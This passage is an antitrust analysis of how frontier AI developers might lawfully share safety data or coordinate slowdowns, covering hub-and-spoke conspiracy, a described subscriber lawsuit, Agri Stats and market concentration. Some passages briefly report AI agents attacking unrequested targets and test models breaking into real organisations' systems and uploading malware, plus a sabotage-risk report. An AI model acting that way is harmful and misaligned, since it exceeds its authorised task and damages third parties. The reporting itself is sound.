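Developers could avoid direct contact by sending everything through an outside evaluator. That helps if the evaluator keeps each developer's information separate, but competitors can also reach an agreement through a third party, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The third party is the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which courts nearly always judge under the rule of reason.

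The Supreme Court inferred such an understanding in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas showing their films after the first run. Each letter listed all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. The distributors complied in substance. For the Court, it was enough that they knew the plan called for joint action and took part, even without proof that they had spoken to each other.

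A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). The retailer persuaded toy makers to withhold popular toys from discount warehouse clubs, and several agreed only on the assurance that their rivals would do the same. These conditional promises established an agreement among the toy makers themselves, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

An evaluator that tests all five developers' models with the same methods, and reports to each developer only on its own models, is no more a hub than an accounting firm with five clients in one industry. It starts to become a hub if it tells C that A and B will hold back any model that fails a certain test, and asks whether C will do the same. An industry body poses a more direct risk because its members usually set its rules together, so a court can treat a rule on model releases as an agreement between them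 without having to show that the body acted as a hub.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would put an evaluator in this position. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, and other developers would be notified and pause work on similar models until the danger had been investigated and reduced. In one version, each developer contracts separately with a mutual auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal pact between developers, but notes that one company's failed test would still suppress another's output. A developer would probably sign only if it expected its rivals to sign too, and a plaintiff would offer that expectation as the rim.

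### Is a coordinated delay illegal per se?

Coordinated delay became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

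1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is unilateral, so it raises no Section 1 problem. The antitrust question concerns coordination among developers. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

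#### The case for the per se rule

An agreement to develop or release models more slowly is, in form, an agreement to limit output, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court on this point from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) and thinks a formal agreement to pause is at real risk of per se treatment. The agencies' old example of the three battery makers, who agreed to keep a better battery off the market, supports this view.

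The novelty of AI may not help the developers much. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts had little experience with antitrust in health care. The Supreme Court replied that the per se rule does not have to be justified again for each industry. A judge also cannot easily tell a sincere delay from a self-interested one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader may keep its lead if its rivals slow down too, and developer A would benefit in the same way from a pact that stopped C from catching up.

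The government has also brought an antitrust case over an agreed pace of technical progress. In 1969 the DOJ sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on dates acceptable to all. The companies settled, so no court decided which rule applied. AI developers would argue that their case differs because they would be delaying a danger to the public rather than a protection for it.

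#### The case for the rule of reason

In *Alston* the Supreme Court reserved the per se rule for restraints that courts know well. Judges have long experience with agreements to limit output but apparently none with agreements to delay a product until it passes a safety test, so the choice of rule may depend largely on which description a court accepts. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient with monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction.

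The developers can also cite *Board of Regents*, in which the Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because teams must agree on some things for the sport to exist at all, though it still struck the limit down. The analogy is imperfect, since developers can build models without agreeing on anything. It fits better if the delay is part of a genuine joint project. If A and B test an unreleased model together and agree that A will not release it until the two-week test ends, the delay is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason.

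An agreement may also qualify for the rule of reason as a product standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a dispute over a private electrical code, the Supreme Court noted that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment and the process for setting them keeps out commercial bias. It added that most lower courts had therefore applied the rule of reason to them. A rule that developers should fix serious safeguard failures before release looks much more like a product standard than a quota does.

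The wording of the promise would therefore matter a great deal:

- *"None of us will release a new model before July 1."* This is close to a plain output restriction, and a court could well condemn it per se. A shared cap on computing power for training would be in similar danger.
- *"Each of us will test our own models by this method and fix serious failures before release."* This resembles a safety standard and would probably get the rule of reason, especially if independent experts wrote it and a company could depart from it without punishment.
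- *"If any of our models fails, all of us will stop work on similar ones."* This is the hardest to predict. A safety finding triggers the delay, but it also stops developers whose own models have not failed anything.

The phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could describe any of the three. Even if a delay avoided the per se rule, the developers would still need a justification that antitrust law accepts, and the Supreme Court has been hostile to the claim that competition is itself unsafe.

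### The September 2026 talks and *Buist v. Anthropic*

Amodei published his essay on September 12, and other industry leaders endorsed it the same day. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety. He did not say the three had agreed to slow anything down. If they were only comparing test results and incidents, the talks were an ordinary information exchange, which is judged under the rule of reason.

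Three days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, contains a single claim under Section 1. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which they call a restraint on output and quality. They want treble damages and an injunction on behalf of paid subscribers nationwide.

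#### The alleged agreement

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and they allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since.

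The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They instead emphasize remarks about a waiver. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

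This is more evidence than the plaintiffs in *Twombly* had. The executives replied to a specific proposal for joint action, and *Interstate Circuit* allows a court to find an agreement when companies knowingly join such a plan. The July statement also supports finding an agreement, because if slowing down alone was against each company's interest, a later slowdown by all of them would be hard to explain without one.

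But agreeing with an essay is different from promising to carry it out. The only concrete commitment attributed to Altman is embedded evaluators, which do not limit progress by themselves. His remark about not waiting for an exemption referred to the work of giving the public confidence in safety. Asking for a waiver is at least as consistent with wanting to obey the law as with planning to break it. A judge applying *Twombly* can also consider the whole essay, including the passages on legal obstacles and on pacing without halting training. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google as partners in the talks and Musk's published reply was a brief endorsement.

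#### The difficulty of showing injury

The plaintiffs' theory, as Levine describes it, is a "quality-adjusted overcharge," in which subscribers pay the same monthly price for a service that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. The plaintiffs do not allege that prices went up.

Suppose developer A charges $20 a month and an unlawful agreement delays its better model by three months. If the better model would have given a subscriber $25 worth of service a month for the same price, the subscriber loses $5 a month, or $15 in total, which trebling raises to $45. To prove this, the subscriber would have to show when A would otherwise have released the model, how much better it would have been, and that A would not have charged more for it. A could answer that its own safety tests would have caused the same delay.

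In *Buist*, even the delay is hard to show. The plaintiffs concede that an agreement from September 2026 has not yet visibly affected products that take months to develop, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. That argument may support their request for an injunction better than their claim for damages, because an injunction requires a threatened loss and damages require an actual one.

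As of October 3, 2026, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and no court had ruled on any of this. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the other three companies' responses on October 15. The court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23. The case was still a proposed class action.

### Signs that an exchange is becoming an agreement on conduct

Felstead points out that commitment, duties to notify, verification, and consequences for defecting make a pause effective and also help to prove an agreement. Someone supervising an exchange can watch for these features.

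| Exchange of facts | Sign of an agreement on conduct |
|---|---|
| A reports that 7 percent of attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded | The members settle on 5 percent as the highest rate at which any of them will release a model |
| B describes a dangerous capability and how it found it | The members expect everyone to stop similar work when B reports one |
| C explains how a safeguard on a released model failed | C says when its next model will come out, and D offers to wait |
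| An evaluator checks that test results are accurate | An evaluator checks that nobody has trained ahead of an agreed schedule |
| E decides to postpone a model and tells the public why | E has to justify to the others why it did not postpone |

A shared release threshold is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can look like a technical standard. Identical thresholds don't prove an agreement, since each developer may have copied the same published standard or be obeying the same law. A developer that sees its rivals' results, sets its own limit at 5 percent and remains free to change it without telling anyone has acted unilaterally. But if it has to ask the others before moving to 6 percent, they have an agreement about releases, even if their contract mentions only the exchange of data.

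## Assessing market power and the likely harm from an exchange

If A, B and C send each other test results and incident reports, and nothing suggests a further agreement about releases, a plaintiff who challenges the exchange itself has to show that it harms competition. Courts look mainly at the structure of the market and the nature of the information, the two factors the Supreme Court named in *Gypsum*.

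### The factors in *Todd v. Exxon*

The most detailed guide to assessing market power and the likely harm from an exchange is Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), which she wrote as a federal appeals judge in New York before joining the Supreme Court. Roberta Todd had sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies on behalf of current and former Exxon employees. Todd claimed that the companies had held down the pay of managers, professionals and technical staff by telling each other what they paid, but not that they had agreed on salaries. The companies together accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue and about the same share of its workforce.

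Jobs differ from company to company, so the companies matched theirs to benchmark jobs at Chevron and agreed on percentage adjustments for differences in responsibility. A consulting firm compiled the pay data. It updated one of the surveys several times a year, and companies could order figures covering as few as three competitors. The companies' personnel staff also met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. According to Todd, Exxon used this information to save $20 million a year on salaries, out of a budget of $800 million.

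The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court reinstated it. At that stage the court had to assume that Todd's allegations were true, so it never found that the companies had broken the law. It also applied a more lenient standard for complaints, which the Supreme Court abandoned six years later in *Twombly*. But judges still use the factors in the opinion.

Sotomayor asked whether the market's structure made it easy for companies to coordinate without an explicit agreement. Such coordination is more likely when a few companies dominate, their products are easy to compare, and the other side of the market cannot wait for a better offer. Fourteen employers is a fairly large number, but she noted that in *Container* the Supreme Court had condemned an exchange among eighteen companies. Jobs are harder to compare than the cardboard boxes in that case, but the employers had made them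 comparable through their matching system. Employees cannot wait for a better offer because they cannot store their labor and sell it later.

She then examined the information and how the companies used it:

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | What Todd alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Past data | Current data and, above all, future plans | Past and current salaries, future budgets |
| Specificity | Industry averages | Details of particular companies or transactions | Data on as few as three companies; company budgets discussed at meetings |
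| Publicity | Anyone can see the data | Only the competitors can see it | Employees could not see it |
| Purpose and meetings | No joint discussion of how to use the data | Frequent meetings, with assurances about its use | Regular meetings, and assurances that companies would use the data to set pay |

Frontier developers' models differ in many ways, which would normally make it harder for the developers to coordinate. But exchanging evaluation results is of little use unless everyone tests in roughly the same way, and a common test makes models easier to compare, as the Chevron benchmarks did for jobs. Developers could answer that the test makes only safety comparable, while customers also choose on price, speed and ability. That argument is good for a test of whether a model refuses to help with nerve agents, but weaker for a test of hacking ability, because the same skill helps a model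 write software.

### The Agri Stats litigation

The best evidence of how these factors work in practice is a series of cases about Agri Stats, which sold data to meat processors. The DOJ sued the company in September 2023, and six states joined. The suit challenged an information exchange for its own effects, a theory the agencies have rarely used, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

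#### How the reports worked

Agri Stats took figures on prices, output, costs and profits directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them, and sent them back in a standard form. Weekly reports contained data 6 to 13 days old, and monthly reports contained data 30 to 60 days old. For each product, a sales report showed a processor how its price compared with the national average and with the top quarter of prices, how it ranked, and how much more it could earn by charging what the others did. Some product categories had only two participants. Grocery stores and restaurants wanted to buy the reports, but Agri Stats refused to sell to them. According to Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that opposes monopolies, the participating processors made more than 90 percent of American sales of broiler chicken, 80 percent of pork sales and 90 percent of turkey sales.

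The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the alleged harm through "market observability", the extent to which companies can see their rivals' strategic choices. Greater observability discourages price cuts even without an agreement, because rivals will notice and match them. It also makes it easier for companies to reach an understanding and to catch whoever breaks it.

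The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products that the reports showed were low-priced as to lower them on products shown to be high-priced. In an ordinary competitive market, the two should happen at about the same rate. Agri Stats had also stopped its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits, so Rysman could compare prices before and after. Allowing for other influences, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when processors stopped taking part. These figures are the top of a range, and no court tested them at trial, but they come from a real change in the market, which is stronger evidence than most plaintiffs can offer.

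The department also listed reliability as a danger sign, because competitors can act more confidently on data they trust. Checks by an outside evaluator make an exchange of risk data much more valuable for safety work, but by the department's reasoning they also make the data more useful for watching rivals.

#### The outcome of the government's case

In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). He had set a trial for May 18, but the parties settled first, and the government filed a proposed judgment on May 7. The Federal Register published *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) on June 5, which opened a 60-day public comment period. After that, the court could approve the judgment if it found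 that doing so was in the public interest. Agri Stats had to follow the terms in the meantime.

Agri Stats has to stop producing sales reports altogether. It may keep reporting production, costs and labor, mostly as industry averages, and it can no longer name the participants or rank them. A monitor will supervise it for up to seven years. Some of the numerical terms invite comparison with the survey conditions that the agencies withdrew in 2023:

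| | 1996 survey conditions | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average; 90 days since the decision for data that reflects production decisions |
| Contributors to a statistic | At least five | At least three |
| Largest contributor | 25 percent | 70 percent |
| Access | No duty to give buyers the data | Most data on sale to any interested buyer |

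The settlement's limits on contributors, which apply to statistics covering at least half of a meat segment's sales, are much looser than the old ones. A sales-weighted average of figures from A, B and C failed the 1996 conditions but would meet the new limits, since A would supply 41 percent of it (35 divided by 85). Treating the new limits as a safe harbor would be a mistake, though, because the government accepted them in a negotiation and they bind one company, as part of a package that also bans price reports and opens the data to buyers.

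In the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement, Assefi, the Antitrust Division's acting head, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. AI developers will often want to do this with risk data. They have a better reason than the meat processors did, because attackers could use a published method of getting around a model's safeguards. But the summary failure rates in a test report rarely help an attacker, so a group that keeps even those from customers would have trouble explaining why.

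#### The government's statements in private cases

The DOJ has also filed statements of interest in lawsuits by meat and potato buyers, in which it explains its view of the law without taking a side on the facts. In a 2024 filing in the pork litigation, it encouraged the court to look at an exchange's justification and market context rather than concentrate on market shares, according to The Sling, a competition policy publication.

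It went further in 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In a frozen potato case on February 27, it argued that competitors act jointly if they share information expecting the others to do the same, even if everything goes through a third party. It also denied that old, aggregated data is always harmless. In the turkey litigation on March 25, it argued that plaintiffs need not show an exchange of individual companies' data or compare prices before and after the exchange. In both filings it said that no legal presumption favors information exchanges.

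These positions weaken some defenses that developers might count on, such as having an evaluator handle all the data or publishing only averages. But judges can reject these positions, and the turkey case shows how much a plaintiff may still have to prove.

#### Two judges, two results

In March 2025, in the private pork litigation, Judge Tunheim refused to rule for Agri Stats and several large producers without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agri Stats, Pork Producers Blocked From Ending Price-Fixing Case* (2025). On July 7, 2026, Judge Harjani in Chicago reached the opposite result in *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), dismissing the claim that the exchange of turkey data was itself unlawful, although 80 to 95 percent of the turkey industry received the reports.

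The two cases differed in what the companies had done with the reports. The turkey reports did not name the other processors whose figures they contained, and most of the five processors before the court had not tried to identify them. In the pork case, there was evidence that companies had tried, with an estimated success rate of 60 percent. The turkey buyers' experts showed how a processor could have calculated a rival's price, but the buyers had no evidence that anyone had done so. Harjani held that theories about how companies could use data do not prove harm without evidence of how they did use it.

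Developers should not rely too heavily on this ruling, because it comes from a single trial judge and the buyers argued the point badly. They gave it five pages of a sixty-page brief and did not explain how their experts' price analysis applied to it. Three of the processors also still faced trial on the separate claim that they had secretly agreed to cut production. A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the evidence for that claim included talk between competitors about production plans, and internal documents with phrases such as "do our part" and "industry discipline". Two of these processors, Butterball and Jennie-O, then settled with the direct buyers. *Turkey price-fixing trial vacated as US judge grants $130.7m settlement* (Vickers and Vasant, 2026) reports that the judge gave the settlements preliminary approval in August and canceled the October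 trial.

The way a developer handles the data after receiving it can give a plaintiff the kind of evidence that was missing in the turkey case. One example is a spreadsheet in which B's product team matches a report's results for "Developer 1" to "Developer 5" with the developers' names. Another is an email that cites a rival's test results as a reason to postpone a launch.

### Defining a market for frontier models

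A plaintiff who relies on market power usually has to define a market first. The standard test is to suppose that all the companies in a proposed market form a cartel and raise prices slightly. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include the alternatives.

Suppose the five developers sell 100 units of use at $10 each, and each unit costs them $4 to provide. Their profit is $600. If they all raise the price by 5 percent, to $10.50, they earn $6.50 on each unit and need to sell about 92.3 units to make the same $600. The increase is profitable if they lose less than about 8 percent of their sales, and in that case the five developers form a market by themselves. If they would lose 15 percent to other suppliers, those suppliers belong in the market too.

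The most obvious other suppliers are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sorts customer emails can probably switch to one easily, but a company that uses the most capable model to find flaws in its software may have no substitute. A plaintiff would therefore try to define a market around customers with demanding tasks, and the developers would cite customers who have switched to open-weight models.

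Products also change faster than lawsuits proceed. Last year's market share may mostly reflect sales of models that nobody uses any more, and a developer with 5 percent of sales may be about to release the best model. Fast turnover helps defendants, because a company that leads for only four months has little lasting power over customers. But if every new leader comes from the same five companies, the group may keep its power even though the leader keeps changing.

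Developers compete on capability more than on price, so asking what customers would do about a 5 percent price rise may miss the harm they care about, which is a model that improves more slowly. The agencies' merger guidelines allow for this by letting the imaginary cartel worsen other terms instead of raising the price. The right question is whether customers would leave if all five developers delayed their next models by three months. This is harder to answer, because companies have records of how customers reacted to past price changes but seldom have comparable records for delays that customers never knew about.

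The developers' own conduct may help a plaintiff define the market. In *Todd*, the oil companies had collected salary data mainly from each other, and the appeals court accepted this as some evidence that they formed a separate labor market. The trial judge had objected that this would let an exchange define its own market. Sotomayor answered that businesses usually know who their competitors are, although this evidence is not enough to support an implausible market. If A to E invite only each other to share test results because nobody else builds comparable models, their invitation list is evidence that the five form a market. Their lawyers could reply that the list reflects which developers have dangerous capabilities to test, and that customers may see more alternatives than safety teams do.

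### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarize a market's structure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. For the five developers:

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,650

Under the agencies' Merger Guidelines of December 2023, which the DOJ still cited in May 2026, a market is highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800. The invented market, at 2,650, is well above that. The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers, together with how much a merger would raise the index. An exchange leaves the developers as separate companies, so it does not change the index. The 2,650 figure therefore helps a plaintiff show that the market is open to coordination, but it creates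 no presumption that the exchange is illegal.

The figure also depends on the market definition. If the market includes four suppliers of open-weight models with 10 percent each, the shares of A to E shrink to 21, 18, 12, 6 and 3 percent, and the index falls to 1,354, below the threshold.

That would help the developers less than it would help companies defending a merger. If the fourteen companies Todd sued were equal in size and made up a whole market, that market would score only 714. The eighteen companies in *Container* would score 556 on the same assumptions. Courts still let Todd's claim go forward and the claim in *Container* succeed because of the information the companies exchanged. A frontier AI market is more concentrated than that on almost any definition, so the nature of the developers' data will probably decide the outcome.

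### Three ways an exchange could harm competition

#### Slower or more uniform releases

An exchange could slow releases even if nobody agrees to wait. Suppose developer A has a model ready. Holding it back for three months would save A $15 million in launch costs and computing power, but if competitor B released a competing model first, A would lose $60 million. A would expect to gain by waiting only if it thought the chance of B going first was below 25 percent (15 divided by 60).

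Without an exchange, A puts the chance at 40 percent, so waiting has an expected loss of $24 million, and A releases now. With an exchange, A learns that B's model still fails basic safeguard tests. A lowers its estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss drops to $3 million, and A waits. Customers therefore get the better model three months later than they would have without the exchange.

The same exchange can also speed up a release. If A had started with an estimate of 10 percent, it would have planned to wait, and results showing that B was nearly ready would have made it release sooner. So economic reasoning alone does not show that sharing test results slows releases. A plaintiff would need evidence from the developers' own planning, and would find it more easily if the results concerned unreleased models and arrived before each launch decision.

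Releases could also become more alike. If every developer sees what failure rate the others accept, each may settle near the middle, since a company that is no worse than its rivals is hard to blame. Customers might then lose the choice between a very cautious model and a more permissive one. Some of that convergence could be an improvement if it makes the most careless developer more careful, and courts would have to separate that benefit from the loss of choice.

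#### Weaker competition to be the safest developer

Developers may compete on safety itself, for example to win hospitals and banks as customers. Suppose developer C can build a new safeguard for $10 million. It expects $14 million in extra profit if its rivals need a year to copy the design, but only $3 million if it must share the design at once. With the exchange, C would lose $7 million by building the safeguard, so it wouldn't build it. The Justice Department made a similar point about meat processing: companies that can quickly copy a rival's efficient methods may improve in the short run, but all of them have less reason to invest in better ones.

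The government's old case against the carmakers over pollution controls rested on a related idea, but it alleged an actual agreement not to compete. With an exchange alone, the harm depends on what developers share. If they share a warning that a certain kind of attack works, each still has to find its own defense, and whoever finds the best one still benefits. Requiring developers to share the defense removes much of that benefit, but it also protects the other four developers' users immediately. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety work developers do to attract customers. They would probably do some of it anyway, to avoid lawsuits or disasters.

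Confidentiality rules could do more damage than the sharing itself. If D's model resists attacks far better than A's, D will want to advertise that. An exchange that forbids members to publish even their own results would keep customers from choosing the safer product. A plaintiff could explain that harm without a complicated economic theory.

To prove this kind of harm, a plaintiff has to show that customers choose models based on safety. Developers who defend an exchange by arguing that it produces the safer models customers want would concede part of that case.

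#### Exclusion of companies outside the group

An exchange can also harm companies outside it. Madhavi Singh makes this argument about Project Glasswing in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Anthropic set up Glasswing in 2026 after deciding its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The members were also to share security information and best practices with each other.

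Singh sees two antitrust risks. Members might use the private flow of technical information to align their market conduct. Excluding others might also count as a concerted refusal to deal, in which competitors jointly deny a rival something it needs. Such refusals can be illegal per se. For instance, Google could secure its browser while competing browser makers could not, and the security company CrowdStrike got a tool that its smaller rivals lacked. Singh adds that the criteria for choosing members were unclear and that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. She wants the government to review the arrangement.

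The best reply is that Anthropic built the model, and under *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) a company acting alone may generally choose its customers. If Apple and Google had no say in who else got access, they did not jointly refuse anyone access. Even a joint exclusion is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. The Court reserved the per se rule for cases such as those where the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete.

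Defenders can also argue that the alternative was probably that nobody outside Anthropic would have had the model. When members repaired widely used software, everyone who ran it became safer, including the members' competitors. The exclusive period was also short. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, although its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

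The reply to the refusal-to-deal criticism is stronger than the criticism, unless evidence emerges that members helped decide whom to leave out. Singh names no company that lost business. Her concern about information is harder to dismiss, because members act jointly when they exchange information, regardless of who chose them, and some of them compete directly. Whether the exchange does harm depends on what they share, and details of a flaw in an operating system reveal little about anyone's prices or plans.

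An exchange that developers run together could not use the *Colgate* defense. Suppose A, B and C share warnings about accounts that write malware, and vote to keep D and E out. The banned users move to D and E, which get no warning, and banks start asking their AI suppliers for proof of membership. E can then argue that its three largest competitors jointly denied it something it needs to win the banks' business. In the Agri Stats case, the government dealt with one-sided access by requiring the company to sell most of its data to any interested buyer. A, B and C could not safely offer working attack methods to any buyer, but that danger does not explain refusing a competing developer that can keep them just as secure.

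## What evaluation results, incident data and risk estimates tell a rival

A single report of risk data can mix harmless and competitively sensitive information. A test record may describe an attack that every developer should know about and also give the date on which an unreleased model was ready for testing. A lawyer therefore has to assess the sensitivity of each item, such as a date, a score or a customer's name. The factors from *Todd* help, but no court appears to have applied them to risk data, so much of what follows rests on inference.

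### Evaluation results

Suppose developer A tells B that testers got a usable answer about nerve agents from A's released model in 7 percent of attempts. B could have found this out by buying access and running the same test. OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models this way, through the public API. The failure rate doesn't help B predict A's prices or next launch. B's sales staff might mention it to a bank choosing between the two companies, which is ordinary competition.

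Dated capability scores for an unreleased model, by contrast, can help a rival estimate when it will launch. Suppose B tests successive versions of its next model for hacking ability and sends A the scores: 48 percent on March 1, 60 percent on April 1, 66 percent on May 1 and 67 percent on June 1. The monthly gains shrink from 12 points to 6 to 1, so A can tell that training is nearly over. If B released its last two models five and seven weeks after their scores leveled off, A can expect a launch between about July 6 and July 20, which is the estimate it needed in the earlier launch example. A can also guess from the hacking scores how well the model will write software.

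Deleting the dates would not help much if B sent each score as soon as it had one. The number of test rounds can also show how far along a model is. A poor safeguard result for an unreleased model reveals something about launch timing, since B is unlikely to launch before fixing the problem.

Some technical fields reveal a developer's costs. Suppose B reports that it spent $3,000 of its own computing power on 2,000 test attempts, and that each attempt used about 500,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that developers count to measure and bill use. That comes to $1.50 per attempt, or $3 per million tokens. If B charges customers $10 per million, A knows roughly how far B could cut its price without losing money on each sale.

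Test methods are usually less sensitive. Rivals can learn little about a developer's prices or schedule from the questions and scoring rules, although a shared test makes models easier to compare. Rivals may still infer a new product from a new test. If C suddenly proposes a test of whether models can safely run laboratory robots, its rivals may suspect that C is building a model to do so.

### Incident data

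The first section's record of 41 accounts that wrote malware is most useful to other developers for the attack technique it describes, which was to split requests across several conversations. Those developers can check their own filters for the same gap, and they learn almost nothing about the company's business from the technique.

The email addresses and payment details behind the 41 accounts identify customers, but the developer wants to lose these customers. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cement Manufacturers* supports sharing this information.

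The name of a legitimate customer is much more sensitive. If criminals hijack a bank's account with B and a report names the bank, A learns that the bank buys from B and may now be unhappy. A could use this to win the bank's business, which would be good for competition. But A and B could also use such reports to avoid each other's customers, or to notice quickly when one of them breaks an understanding to do so.

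A percentage can reveal usage volumes even in a report with no sales figures. If B reports that the 41 accounts were 0.005 percent of its business accounts, anyone can calculate that it has 820,000 of them. If its next quarterly report gives 45 accounts, or 0.0045 percent, the total has grown by 22 percent in three months, to 1 million.

Sharing repair costs can help companies raise prices together. In the earlier example, each unit of use sold for $10 and cost $4 to provide. Suppose a new filter adds 40 cents to that cost. A developer that raises its price to $10.40 risks losing customers if its rivals' costs have not gone up. If all five developers have told each other that they have the same added cost, each can raise its price with more confidence that the others will follow. Repair times can also matter, because they show how long a product will be unavailable or limited.

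The same record may be harmless if it doesn't go to a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while incident reporting is when a company notifies an authority after a defined event. B can give a regulator its customers' names and repair costs without telling A anything, as long as the regulator keeps them confidential. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other minor events that fall below a reporting threshold. Developers would therefore often send each other the least serious incidents, in which customer details and costs are least likely to be necessary.

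Public disclosures in July 2026 provided much of the safety value of an exchange between developers while revealing little of the competitively sensitive data. OpenAI announced that several of its models had gotten into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

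Anthropic described the incidents in some detail but did not name the affected companies, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). One model, told to attack a fictional company, instead attacked a real one with the same name and stole several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malware to a public collection of Python software. Any rival could learn from this to check that its test environments are cut off from the internet. One of the three models was unreleased, but Anthropic said it was an internal research model not meant for general release, so naming it revealed little about future products.

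Publication can only partly replace an exchange. The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic did not discover any of them until after OpenAI's announcement, so the information reached other developers months late. Developers also can't safely publish working instructions for an attack that others have not yet blocked.

### Risk estimates

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report covered models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A rival could learn from it how Anthropic reasons about such risks, but not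 what Anthropic would sell next or when. Such an estimate would also be of low antitrust concern in a private exchange.

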